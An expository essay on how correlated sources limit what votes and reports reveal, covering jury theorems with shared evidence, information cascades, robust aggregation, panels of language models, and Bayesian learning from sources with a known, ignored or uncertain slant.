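The votes are a garbling of the evidence, so they can never be more informative than the evidence. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, a unanimous "guilty" vote from 12 independent jurors who are each right 62% of the time gives odds of about 356 to 1. With shared evidence, no vote can push the odds above 4 to 1. Starting from even odds, a court that convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 95% could therefore never convict on the jury's vote. Dietrich and List point out that even ten million unanimous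 jurors would not be enough. The court could convict only if it had put the probability of guilt above about 83% before the vote.

The votes are still independent given the evidence but no longer given the state. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and then sees ten jurors vote "not guilty". If the jurors were independent, the observer would still put the probability that the eleventh will err at 0.38. With shared evidence, the observer becomes almost certain that the evidence is misleading and raises that probability to 0.70.

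In earlier models, jurors could follow an opinion leader or belong to a school of thought. Dietrich and List note that the majority's accuracy in those models still tends to 1 if the votes are not too highly correlated, though more slowly. In their own model, the limit is below 1.

### Competence and independence

Secret ballots do not make votes independent, because jurors can make the same mistake without speaking to each other. Besides evidence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared concepts, shared methods and the heat or noise of a room as common causes of votes. Votes would be independent given all of these causes. But some combinations of causes mislead most people, and given those combinations, the assumption that every juror is right more than half the time fails. In the example above, jurors are competent given the state, but their votes are independent only given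 the evidence, and for some evidence the jurors are not competent.

In 2013, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a theorem that avoids this conflict. It allows the jurors' accuracy to vary with the circumstances, as long as, for every positive d, an accuracy of 1/2 + d is at least as likely as one of 1/2 − d. The example meets this condition because an accuracy of 0.7 is four times as likely as one of 0.3. Under this condition, larger juries are more reliable, but the probability that the majority is right approaches a limit below 1 unless jurors are competent in all circumstances.

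If the condition fails, a larger jury can be less accurate than a single juror. Suppose jurors are right 95% of the time in the 40% of cases that are easy, but only 40% of the time in the other 60%, which are deceptive. A single juror is again right 62% of the time. A jury of 101 reaches the correct verdict in nearly all the easy cases and almost none of the deceptive ones, so it is right about 41% of the time.

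A learner who knows these figures and sees the votes of a very large jury can still learn the truth. If the defendant is guilty, the share of "guilty" votes is close to either 95% or 40%. If the defendant is innocent, it is close to either 5% or 60%. These four shares all differ, so a 60% majority for "guilty" shows that the defendant is innocent. In the earlier example, the share is close to either 70% or 30% whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so identification fails however the votes are read.

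### The effective number of independent votes

A simple formula describes how correlation reduces the value of extra votes. Suppose there are n votes, and whether one is correct has correlation ρ with whether any other is correct, given the state. If a single vote has variance σ², the share of correct votes has variance

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

This is the variance that n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes would produce, so the formula gives the effective number of independent votes. As n grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, ten votes count as 5.3, a hundred count as 9.2, and no number of votes counts as more than 10. With a correlation of 0.01, a hundred votes count as 50.

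A slant common to a set of numerical measurements makes their errors equally correlated. If the errors are also normally distributed, the formula describes exactly how much the learner can find out, because the average of the measurements contains all their information about the state.

For votes, the formula is only a rough guide. In the jury with 20% misleading evidence, the correlation is 0.109, so 101 jurors count as 8.5 independent ones, and a larger jury can never count as more than 9.2. Nine independent jurors who are each right 62% of the time reach a correct majority 77% of the time, which is close to the true limit of 80%. But in the jury that sees easy and deceptive cases, the correlation is 0.31 and the ceiling is 3.2 jurors, even though a learner who sees all the votes can become certain. The correlation between pairs of votes does not show whether the long-run pattern of votes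 differs between the states.

### When the correlation is unknown

Researchers often know how reliable each source is but have not observed the sources together, so they cannot calculate the effective number of votes. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) look for the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff, meaning its average payoff under the worst correlation that fits what the learner knows.

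In their example, a health agency writes a guideline for a Covid treatment. Patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treating a Covid patient gains 30, and treating a flu patient loses 20. Coughs occur in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and fevers in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. No study has recorded how often the two symptoms occur together.

| Who receives the treatment | Payoff if symptoms are conditionally independent | Guaranteed payoff |
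|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a cough | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Everyone without a fever | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Everyone with a cough or without a fever | 8.75 | 7.5 |

The third rule is best if the symptoms are independent given the disease. Its payoff falls to 7.5 if every Covid patient without a fever has a cough but no flu patient without a fever does, because the rule then treats as few Covid patients and as many flu patients as possible.

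No rule can guarantee more than 8.5, because for all the agency knows, every patient without a fever has a cough, whichever disease they have. Even if the agency knew this was true, it would do best to treat exactly the patients who cough, so information about fevers would not help. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that for every decision with two states and two actions, the safest strategy is to use the source that is best on its own and ignore the rest.

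A verdict of guilty or not guilty is such a decision. Following one juror who is right 60% of the time guarantees 60% accuracy, whatever the other jurors do, while a majority vote of 101 such jurors guarantees only about 21%. In the worst case, either no juror errs or exactly 51 do, which is the fewest errors that can produce a wrong verdict.

With more than two actions, using several sources can be safest. Suppose the agency also has a flu treatment that gains 30 for a flu patient and loses 20 for a Covid patient. Basing both treatments on the same symptom guarantees 15 in total, while using coughs for the Covid treatment and fevers for the flu treatment guarantees 17. With two states, the learner never needs more sources than the number of actions minus one, however many are available. Each useful source is the best one for some part of the decision.

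Ignoring correlation can lead a learner to act when the safest strategy is to refrain. Suppose she gains 1 by acting if the state is "yes" and loses 9 if it is "no", so she should act only if the odds of "yes" are above 9 to 1. She starts with even odds and receives two "yes" reports from sources that are each right 80% of the time. Either report alone gives odds of 4 to 1, which is too low. If the sources are conditionally independent, the two reports together give odds of 16 to 1 and she should act. If she doesn't know the correlation, the safest strategy is to refrain, because the second report might be a copy of the first. That is too cautious if she knows that copying is rare.

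### Disagreement as evidence

Correlation doesn't always make sources less informative. *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation* (Cheng and Börgers, 2024) assumes two states and uses the Blackwell order to rank pairs of experts whose individual accuracies are fixed but whose errors can be related in different ways.

For example, two experts might each be right 75% of the time in either state, with even prior odds.

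| How the experts' errors are related | Accuracy of a guess | Payoff from acting or refraining, gain 1 or lose 9 |
|---|---|---|
| They always err together | 75% | 0 |
| They err independently | 75% | 0 |
| They never err together | 75% | 0.25 |
| They never err together if the answer is "yes", and always err together if it is "no" | 87.5% | 0.25 |

If the experts never err together, they disagree half the time and are right whenever they agree. This pair Blackwell dominates the independent pair, although a plain guess at the truth is no more accurate with it.

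In the last row, the experts can disagree only if the answer is "yes", so disagreement makes the learner certain of "yes". Two reports of "no" make the learner certain of "no", because the experts are never both wrong when the answer is "yes". Two reports of "yes" leave the learner uncertain.

Cheng and Börgers prove that a conditionally independent pair is always dominated by some pair that disagrees more often. They also show how to find the undominated pairs by maximising the probabilities of certain disagreements. But how often experts disagree overall is not a reliable measure of how informative they are. The pair in the last row disagrees 25% of the time on average, less than the independent pair's 37.5%, but is more informative. Someone choosing a committee also cannot always find experts whose errors are related in these ways.

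### Voting in turn

So far the jurors have voted without seeing one another's votes. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models in which people decide one after another. Each person has a private signal and sees what earlier people did, but not their signals.

Suppose each juror has a conditionally independent signal that is right with probability 0.7. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, and each juror wants to cast a correct vote. The first juror votes according to her signal. The second does the same if his signal agrees with her vote. If it conflicts, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

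If the first two votes are both "guilty", the third juror votes "guilty" whatever her own signal. Even if her signal points to innocence, it only cancels out the first vote, and the second vote is still some evidence of guilt. Her vote therefore reveals nothing about her signal. Every later juror is in the same position, and this is called an information cascade. If the first two votes differ, the second juror's signal must have conflicted with the first vote, so the two votes cancel out and the process starts again with the third juror.

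Each pair of jurors starts a correct cascade with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3/2 = 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7/2 = 0.195. With the remaining probability of 0.21, their votes differ and no cascade starts. After ten votes, only about one jury in 2,500 has not yet settled. A cascade is wrong with probability 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195) = 24.7%, so about a quarter of juries settle permanently on the wrong verdict.

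If 101 jurors with the same signals voted secretly and simultaneously, they would reach the wrong verdict only about 0.0013% of the time. Jurors who vote in turn have the same information, but once a cascade starts, their votes stop revealing their signals. The first juror is right 70% of the time, and even an unlimited number of later jurors would raise the accuracy by only about five percentage points.

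The tie-breaking rule makes a large difference. If the second juror follows his own signal instead of tossing a coin, the later jurors can tell from his vote exactly what his signal was. A cascade then starts only when one side leads by two signals, and it is wrong 15.5% of the time. The second juror is right 70% of the time under either rule, so he has no reason of his own to prefer the one that helps the later jurors.

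Cascades are also easy to overturn. With coin tosses, two votes for one side give odds of only about 3 to 1, however many jurors follow them. A juror with a contrary signal that is right 80% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 4, would vote against the cascade.

### Signals without an upper limit

A wrong cascade can last for ever because no juror's signal is strong enough to break it. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that the possible strength of signals determines whether learning succeeds when there are two states and everyone sees all earlier actions. As Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, people eventually settle on the correct action if and only if private signals are unbounded. Signals are unbounded if, whatever someone believed before, some possible signal, however rare, would make them as close to certain as one likes.

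A signal that is right 99.9% of the time fails this test because its likelihood ratio never exceeds 999. A measurement with normally distributed errors passes because extreme readings can provide arbitrarily strong evidence. If a group is choosing wrongly, someone will eventually get a reading extreme enough to make them choose differently, and later people can learn from that choice. Learning may still be slow. In 2019, Dinah Rosenberg and Nicolas Vieille found a condition for learning to be efficient in certain senses, and normally distributed signals do not meet it.

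With three or more states, unbounded signals are much harder to find. Suppose the state is 1, 2 or 3, and each signal is the state plus a normal error with standard deviation 1.2. A very high reading makes state 3 almost certain and a very low one makes state 1 almost certain, but no reading makes state 2 almost certain. For any reading, the likelihood ratio for state 2 against state 1 times the ratio for state 2 against state 3 is about 2. So a reading that strongly favours state 2 over one neighbour also favours the other neighbour over state 2.

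Kartik and colleagues show that people can learn to choose correctly in this example. They replace unbounded signals with a condition they call excludability, which requires that for any two actions, some signal can convince a person that the first is better than the second. If state 2 is true, an early person may be unable to reach the correct choice, action 2, but a high reading can rule out action 1 and a low reading can rule out action 3. In their simulations, people switch between actions 1 and 3 until the public evidence makes action 2 attractive, and they eventually settle on it.

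Excludability depends on people's payoffs as well as their signals. Kartik and colleagues prove that it holds when three conditions are met. The states must be ordered, people who prefer a higher action to a lower one must never switch to preferring the lower one as the state rises, and signals must be able to make people almost certain that the state is at least, or at most, any given value. Their results also cover networks in which people see only some of the earlier actions.

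### Blackwell's order when people learn from one another

A Blackwell-dominant source is better for anyone who decides alone, but it can be worse for people who decide in turn. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (Sato and Shimizu, 2025) shows this with two sources that sometimes reveal the state and otherwise return a blank.

Suppose people decide in turn whether to buy a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buying gains 1 if the product is good and loses 3 if it is bad. Each person consults the same kind of source independently and sees who has already bought.

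| | Source P | Source Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of revealing a good product | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of revealing a bad product | 80% | 80% |
| First person's average payoff | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Second person's average payoff | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Third person's average payoff | 0.468 | 0.488 |

P dominates Q, because someone with P can imitate Q by replacing two-thirds of the reports that reveal a good product with blanks, so the first person is better off with P. With Q, a blank has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 in favour of a good product, so the first person buys after a blank and refrains only if the source reveals a bad product. Others can therefore infer from a refusal that the product is bad. With P, a blank has a ratio of only 2, so the first person refrains after either a blank or bad news, and others cannot tell which occurred. From the second person onward, this loss of information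 outweighs P's advantage.

Sato and Shimizu call one source more socially valuable than another if everyone in the sequence does at least as well with it, whatever the decision problem and whichever equilibrium they play. This order is strictly stronger than Blackwell's. For one source to rank above another, people who see only each other's actions must do at least as well with it as people who see each other's signals would do with the other source. The higher-ranked source must therefore be unbounded, unless the other is useless. Improving a juror's accuracy from 70% to 99% would not be enough, because the juror's signal would still be bounded.

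A source that is conclusive often enough does meet the requirement. Sato and Shimizu prove that one source is more socially valuable than another if a third source, which either reveals the state or returns an uninformative blank, lies between them in the Blackwell order. A source is therefore more socially valuable than a 70% accurate signal if it proves guilt for at least 40% of guilty defendants and innocence for at least 40% of innocent ones. If each juror's signal reveals the truth exactly 40% of the time and is otherwise blank, a juror who gets a blank can copy the previous vote without hiding anything useful. The tenth juror then errs 0.3% of the time.

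### Panels of language models

Researchers have tested whether panels of language models behave more like independent jurors or like jurors who share evidence. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) asked five open models yes-or-no or true-or-false questions from four sets, covering factual knowledge, common sense, expert-level problems and forecasts of events after the models' training. The researchers drew 25 answers to each question from each model and also pooled the five models' answers into a panel of 125 votes.

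None of the five voting rules tested consistently beat a single answer, even though 25 answers cost 25 times as much. The effect of a majority vote varied by model and question set. The table gives the results for BoolQ, a set of factual questions, and for the yes-or-no questions in the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | BoolQ, one answer | BoolQ, majority of 25 | Expert questions, one answer | Expert questions, majority of 25 |
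|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

The samples were small, with 35 questions in the expert set and 100 in each of the others. The majority's accuracy on BoolQ has a margin of error of about eight to ten percentage points, so the results do not rule out modest gains. On the forecasts, every voting rule did about as well as chance.

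In Dietrich and List's model, all the jurors' votes depend on the same testimony. Repeated answers from one language model help so little for the same reason, since they all depend on the same training. As the number of answers to a question grows, the majority settles on the model's most frequent answer, and its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most frequent answer in only 2.9% of cases.

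Different models also gave the same wrong answer on 53% of the mathematics questions that several of them got wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then showed models 10,000 random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no correct answer, but the choices of some pairs of models still had a correlation of up to 0.35. If a panel's errors were correlated to that degree, its effective number of votes could never exceed 2.9.

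On the expert questions, the models were right far less than half the time, so a learner who knew this could do better by reversing their answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. The rule can find the right answer when only a minority votes for it, if that minority knows that most people are wrong. On the expert questions, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time, but on other sets the opposite did no better than chance. To gain from reversing the rule's choice, a learner would have to know in advance which kind of question she faced.

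Panels do better when their members make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across several models to decide which candidate answer to accept. This beat choosing the most frequent answer on all seven reasoning benchmarks tested, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The paper attributes the gains to less correlated errors, but it also finds that some errors are shared across models and that consensus cannot remove them.

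Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, use Blackwell's theorem to set an upper limit on what any such panel can achieve. The result of a vote, or of a debate in which models exchange arguments over several rounds, depends only on what the models privately know and any randomness in the procedure. Both results are therefore garblings of the pooled private information, and neither can be more useful than that information in any decision problem.

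The limit applies to an ideal Bayesian who has all the models' information and knows how it is correlated. A debate could still help an actual model draw a conclusion that follows from information it already has. The limit also doesn't come with a method for reaching it in practice, since nobody can extract everything a model learned in training.

Zhang and colleagues approximate the ideal by estimating each model's probabilities for the possible answers and multiplying them together. With equal prior probabilities, this is exactly right if the models' information is conditionally independent. If it isn't, the result is overconfident because shared information counts more than once.

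In tests with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on six sets of multiple-choice questions, this method beat majority voting on every set, by between 2.7 and 11.8 percentage points. Its lead over the best competing method was smaller, at most 1.7 points. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, majority voting was right 80.3% of the time, the best single model 82.7%, and multiplying the probabilities 84.3%.

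One competing method, which used the models' accuracies and the correlations between their answers, also beat majority voting on all six sets, by 0.3 to 2.4 points. Another allowed for some dependence by learning a separate weight for each model from about 300 examples, but it did worse than majority voting on two sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can work better when there is little data for learning the dependence. They also found that adding models eventually stopped helping, which they attribute to overlap in what the models had learned.

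## A source whose slant is known, ignored or uncertain

A single source, like a panel whose members share their mistakes, can lean toward one verdict whatever the facts. This tendency is its slant. Suppose a source repeatedly answers a yes-or-no question, reporting "yes" 90% of the time if the answer is yes and 55% of the time if it is no. Its reports are independent given the answer, the learner starts at even odds, and the true answer is no.

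About 55 of every 100 reports will be "yes". What the learner makes of them depends on what she believes about the two rates.

### A slant the learner knows

If she knows both rates, a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.55, or 1.64, in favour of yes. A "no" has a ratio of 0.45/0.1, or 4.5, in favour of no, because this source seldom reports "no" when the answer is yes. After 55 reports of "yes" and 45 of "no", the odds are about 4 × 10^17 to 1 that the answer is no, even though most reports were "yes".

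The evidence from "yes" reports and "no" reports balances when 75.3% of the reports are "yes". In the long run she concludes that the answer is yes if the share is above this level and no if it is below. The share tends to 90% when the answer is yes and 55% when it is no, so she eventually learns the truth in both cases.

A known slant need not slow learning. A source that is right 90% of the time in one state and 45% in the other has an average accuracy of 67.5% across the two. Its Chernoff information is 0.089, compared with 0.065 for a source that is right 67.5% of the time in both states. When the number of reports is large and fixed in advance, an observer who knows the slant therefore needs about a quarter fewer reports from the slanted source to reach the same error rate.

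### A slant the learner ignores

Now suppose she is sure that the source is right 75% of the time whichever answer is true, like the labellers in the earlier example. In 100 reports, "yes" leads by 10 on average, and a lead of 10 again gives odds of 59,049 to 1, but this time in favour of the wrong answer. She may still avoid this error by chance, because "yes" fails to lead in about 18% of samples of 100. In samples of 1,000, that happens less than once in a thousand times, and as the reports accumulate she becomes certain that the answer is yes.

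Her model fits the reports badly in either state. If the source were right 75% of the time, the chance of exactly 55 "yes" reports in 100 would be about one in 150,000 if the answer were yes and one in 9 billion if it were no. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of these two probabilities, which favors "yes" by 59,049 to 1.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result. Under certain conditions, the posterior of a learner with a wrong model ends up confined to what Berk called the asymptotic carrier, the hypotheses allowed by her prior that have the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution of signals. Here the true distribution is 55% "yes". Its divergence is 0.094 nats from the 75% she expects if the answer is yes, and 0.204 nats from the 25% she expects if the answer is no. An average report therefore gives her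 0.110 nats of evidence for the wrong answer, the difference between the two divergences.

If her model is correct, the carrier contains only the truth. If it is wrong, the carrier can contain several hypotheses, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on one of them. The learner who mistook fair coin tosses for 75% accurate labels was in this position, because 50% is equally far from 75% and 25%. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to unknowns as complex as a whole curve and gives conditions that determine how fast the posterior gathers around the best-fitting hypotheses.

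When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, the posterior can favour those with many slight variations that fit almost as well. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which an arbitrarily small error in the learner's model changes which hypothesis is favoured, and so abruptly changes her long-run belief.

### Which mistakes do the most harm

A learner who is slightly wrong about the rates still reaches the truth. She learns completely if the share of "yes" reports that would leave her undecided is between 55% and 90%. The learner who assumed 75% accuracy failed because her share was 50%.

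Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, use this idea to rank learning biases. They call one bias less harmful than another if it gives a higher average payoff in every decision problem, calculated with the true probabilities rather than the learner's own. They compare biases after a single signal and after many.

With two states, one learner does at least as well as another after a single signal if, for every signal, her likelihood ratio lies between the true ratio and the other learner's. After many signals, the comparison depends on an "efficiency index", which, for learners who eventually find the truth, is the exponential rate at which their chance of a mistake falls. A mistake requires the share of "yes" reports to stray by chance from its true value to the share that leaves the learner undecided. The index is the KL divergence of the undecided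 share from the true one, in whichever state that divergence is smaller.

The two comparisons can conflict. For example, one learner might believe that the source reports "yes" 56% of the time when the answer is no, although the true rate is 55%. Another might know the correct rates but shift their log odds only a third as far as they should after each report.

| Learner | Odds for yes after one "yes" | Odds for no after one "no" | Share of "yes" at which she is undecided | Efficiency index |
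|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rates | 1.64 | 4.50 | 75.3% | 0.089 |
| Believes 56% instead of 55% | 1.61 | 4.40 | 75.7% | 0.084 |
| Gives each report a third of its weight | 1.18 | 1.65 | 75.3% | 0.089 |

After one report, the learner who is a percentage point out does at least as well as the timid one in every decision, but after enough reports, the timid one does better in every decision where the best action depends on the answer. The timid learner gives every report a third of its weight, which doesn't change the share of reports at which the evidence balances, so she is undecided at the right point. Frick and colleagues prove that, with two states, such uniform over- or underreaction is the only bias that achieves the same index as correct updating.

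They conclude that some large biases are less harmful than some vanishingly small ones, but the ranking doesn't measure the size of the difference. The learner who believes 56% needs only about 5% more reports than the timid learner to reach the same low error rate.

Real biases are often uneven. Frick and colleagues cite an experiment by Mobius and co-authors in which people gave good news about their own ability 27% of its proper weight and bad news 17%. If the news is right 80% of the time, people still learn the truth as long as neither weight is more than four times the other. In the long run, these people learn more slowly because the two weights differ, not because both are low. When a bias eventually makes people certain of a wrong answer, the ranking is partly reversed, because they are better off becoming certain slowly.

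### A learner who is unsure of the rates

The learner might instead admit that she doesn't know how often the source reports "yes" in either state. She then has a probability density for the rate p if the answer is yes, f_yes(p), and another if the answer is no, f_no(p). After n reports, of which k are "yes", Bayes' rule multiplies her prior odds by

∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) f_yes(p) dp / ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) f_no(p) dp.

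The factor p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) appears in both integrals. It peaks at k/n, the observed share of "yes", and the peak narrows as reports accumulate. In the limit only the densities at the long-run share ρ matter. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if both densities are continuous and positive everywhere, the odds tend to

prior odds × f_yes(ρ)/f_no(ρ).

She therefore learns ρ exactly but not the answer. Suppose she thinks higher rates are more likely if the answer is yes and lower rates are more likely if it is no, with densities 2p and 2(1 − p). The integrals give odds for yes of (k + 1)/(n − k + 1). With 55 "yes" reports in 100, the odds are 56 to 46, a posterior of 54.9%. With 550,000 in a million, the posterior is 55.0%, and more reports will barely change it.

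Another learner with the same densities who began at odds of 4 to 1 in favour of yes would end at 4.9 to 1. Both would expect 55% of future reports to be "yes", in line with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of forecasts, but they would permanently disagree about the answer.

Even a little doubt about the source can change the outcome. Suppose the learner is 99% sure that the source is right 75% of the time. She gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the reports are unrelated to the answer and that the rate of "yes" could be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows how her beliefs change as reports accumulate, when exactly 55% of them are "yes".

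| Reports | Odds for yes if she is certain of 75% accuracy | Odds for yes if she has 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 40 | 81 | 11.3 |
| 60 | 729 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 59,049 | 1.07 |

At first she makes the same mistake as the learner with no doubt. Once she has enough reports to see that the share is neither 75% nor 25%, she stops trusting the source and returns to her prior. This keeps her from becoming certain that the answer is yes, though she still doesn't learn that it is no.

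Acemoglu and colleagues defend this kind of reversal with an example about academic promotion. A department tells its university's president, who works in another field, that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. The president approves a candidate with three papers in the journal and would favour one with five even more. But if the candidate had 20, 200 or 2,000 papers there, the president would at some point begin to doubt the department's description and give the papers less weight. Similarly, traces of radioactive material at three sites might be strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, while traces at every site in the country would suggest faulty instruments.

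### Two people who see the same reports

If a learner's doubt about a source's slant is small enough, she can be nearly certain that she will find the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that as her densities over the signal's rate concentrate on a different value for each state, the probability she assigns to becoming almost certain of the true state tends to 1. They also find that two such learners may not expect to agree with each other.

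For example, suppose a source is equally accurate in both states. Ann is 99% sure that its accuracy is between 74.5% and 75.5%, while Ben is 99% sure that it is between 76.5% and 77.5%. Each spreads the other 1% evenly over all possible accuracies. If 75% of the reports are "yes", the probability density Ann assigns to that share is 99.01 if the answer is yes and 0.01 if it is no, so her odds for yes rise by a factor of 9,901. Ben's density is 0.01 in both cases, so he returns to his prior. As Liang explains, any share that convinces one of them is uninformative to the other.

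Before seeing any reports, Ann is therefore about 99% sure that she will learn the answer and that Ben will not, and Ben is equally sure of the reverse. Narrowing the two ranges and moving them closer together doesn't help as long as they don't overlap.

The fragility theorem generalises the example. In any model where two people are certain of the rates, even if they agree on them, adding an arbitrarily small amount of suitably chosen doubt can make both almost certain that they will end up far apart. Not every kind of doubt has this effect. If Ann and Ben had the same prior and the same densities, they would always agree.

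Expecting to disagree can change what people do. In an example by Acemoglu and colleagues, Ben owns an asset that pays 1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. He gives yes a probability of 1/3, and Ann gives it 2/3. Ann can make him an offer now or after they have both seen a long run of reports. If both were certain of the same rates, they would value the asset equally after the reports, so Ann would buy now for 1/3 and expect to gain 1/3. With the small doubts above, she expects to learn whether the asset pays while Ben is still willing to sell for 1/3. She then waits, because waiting gives her a 2/3 chance of gaining about 2/3, for an expected gain of about 4/9.

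### Thin and fat tails

Whether a small doubt leads to lasting disagreement depends on how quickly a person's density falls away from the rate she considers most likely. Acemoglu and colleagues compare exponential tails, such as those of the normal distribution, with polynomial tails, such as those of the Pareto and t-distributions. The densities they consider keep their shape but narrow as the doubt shrinks.

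The same comparison matters to a single learner. Suppose she thinks the source is right about 75% of the time, so she expects about 75% "yes" reports if the answer is yes and 25% if it is no. The actual share, 55%, is 20 percentage points below the first figure and 30 above the second. The table gives her limiting odds for yes when her densities are normal and when they are Cauchy, a t-distribution whose tails fall in proportion to the inverse square of the distance from the center.

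| Width of the density (standard deviation or Cauchy scale) | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 12 | 2.00 |
| 5 percentage points | 22,026 | 2.18 |
| 2 percentage points | about 10^27 | 2.24 |
| Limit as the width shrinks | Infinite | 2.25 |

If the tails are normal, she prefers the nearer explanation more strongly as she becomes more confident in her model, but if they are Cauchy, the ratio of the densities only approaches (30/20)², or 2.25, as the densities narrow.

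Normal tails lead two people to agree even when they expect different accuracies. Suppose Ann expects an accuracy of about 75%, Ben expects about 60%, and 75% of the signals are "yes". That share is closer to what Ben expects if the answer is yes (60%) than if it is no (40%). If his uncertainty about the accuracy is small and has normal tails, he becomes nearly certain of yes, as Ann does. If the tails fall with the square of the distance from the expected share, his odds on yes approach (35/15)², or 5.4 to 1, and he stays at 84%.

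However, learners can agree on a wrong answer. The learner in the table becomes certain of one because her beliefs have thin tails, and a second learner with similar beliefs would too. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that fat tails arise naturally when someone is unsure how uncertain to be. For instance, a normal distribution with an unknown variance can become a t-distribution.

Even when beliefs eventually separate, they may first come close together. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any chosen length of time, two people whose beliefs are close to a model that guarantees agreement will probably agree closely for that long if the doubt is small enough. The first reports allow only coarse distinctions, and the two models hardly differ on those. In a case like Ann and Ben's, with priors of 2/3 and 1/3 and accuracies known to about a tenth of a percentage point, the expected disagreement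 falls at first, starts to grow rapidly only after about 30 reports, and eventually approaches 5/9. Most people receive a limited number of reports, so the early period of agreement may be the one that matters to them.

### How much doubt a learner should allow

These results assume full support, which means the learner gives some density to every possible rate in every state. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a learner who rules out rates mistakes small probabilities for zero. The learner who was certain of 75% accuracy had to attribute the 55% share to chance, however many reports she received, and her forecasts of future reports stayed wrong.

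Full support also makes complete learning from this source impossible by assumption, even if the learner has good reason to exclude some rates. She can learn the answer without knowing the rates exactly. If she knows only that the source reports "yes" more than 80% of the time when the answer is yes and less than 70% when it is no, she can conclude from a 55% share of "yes" reports that the answer is no. Knowing only that "yes" reports are more common when the answer is yes would not be enough, because a share of 55% could then occur in either state.

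A learner with full support can come very close to certainty if she has seen the source's record. For example, she might start with every rate equally likely in each state and check the source on 40 questions whose answers she already knows. It reported "yes" on 18 of the 20 questions where the answer was yes, and on 11 of the 20 where it was no. If the share of "yes" reports on a new question settles at 55%, her densities at that share favour no by about 217 to 1. If she checks 200 questions and finds the same proportions, the ratio is about 3 trillion to 1. More reports on the new question cannot take her past these limits, so more calibration helps her more than more reports. This assumes that the source's rates are the same on the new question as on the old ones.

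Frick and colleagues find that allowing for uncertainty about a source's slant can also slow learning. Suppose a cautious learner knows that the source reports "yes" 90% of the time when the answer is yes, but thinks the rate when the answer is no could be either 55% or 70%. She will eventually learn the answer, but a share of "yes" reports around 80% is now ambiguous, because it could come from a rate of 70% or 90%. Her efficiency index falls to 0.034, however small a probability she gives to the 70% rate. The learner who is sure the rate is 56%, and has therefore excluded the true rate, has an index of 0.084 and will do better in every decision once there are enough reports.

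Restricting the model looks good in that comparison because the restriction happens to be nearly right. The learner who was sure of 75% accuracy also restricted her model, and she became certain of something false. There is therefore good reason to exclude rates when a track record or an understanding of how the source works supports doing so. Without such evidence, a learner who allows for more rates may learn less or more slowly, but she is better protected against serious error.

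### Measurements with a common slant

A slant can also affect numerical measurements. Suppose the state is a number, and each measurement equals the state plus a slant plus a separate random error. The slant is unknown but the same for all measurements, like that of a badly adjusted scale. It has mean zero. The state and the slant each have prior variance 1, and each random error has variance 1. All these quantities are independent and normally distributed.

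The average of n measurements equals the state plus the slant plus an error with variance 1/n. Given this average, the variance of the state is

1 − 1/(2 + 1/n).

The posterior variance of the state is 0.667 after one measurement, 0.524 after ten and 0.5025 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.5. The learner finds out the sum of the state and the slant, but not how much each contributes. If the average settles at 2, her best estimate is 1 for each.

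If each measurement comes from a different instrument, with its own independent slant of mean zero, the slants behave like extra random error and average out. The variance of the state is 1/(1 + n/2), which is 0.02 after a hundred measurements and tends to zero as n grows. The learner must know that the mean is zero. If the makers of the instruments all followed the same faulty standard, the mean slant would be an unknown slant common to every instrument.

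She can also learn completely from the single scale if a second source measures its slant. For example, she could weigh an object whose weight she knows. With a hundred measurements of each kind and the same random errors, the variance of the state is again about 0.02, and it tends to zero as the numbers of both kinds of measurement grow.

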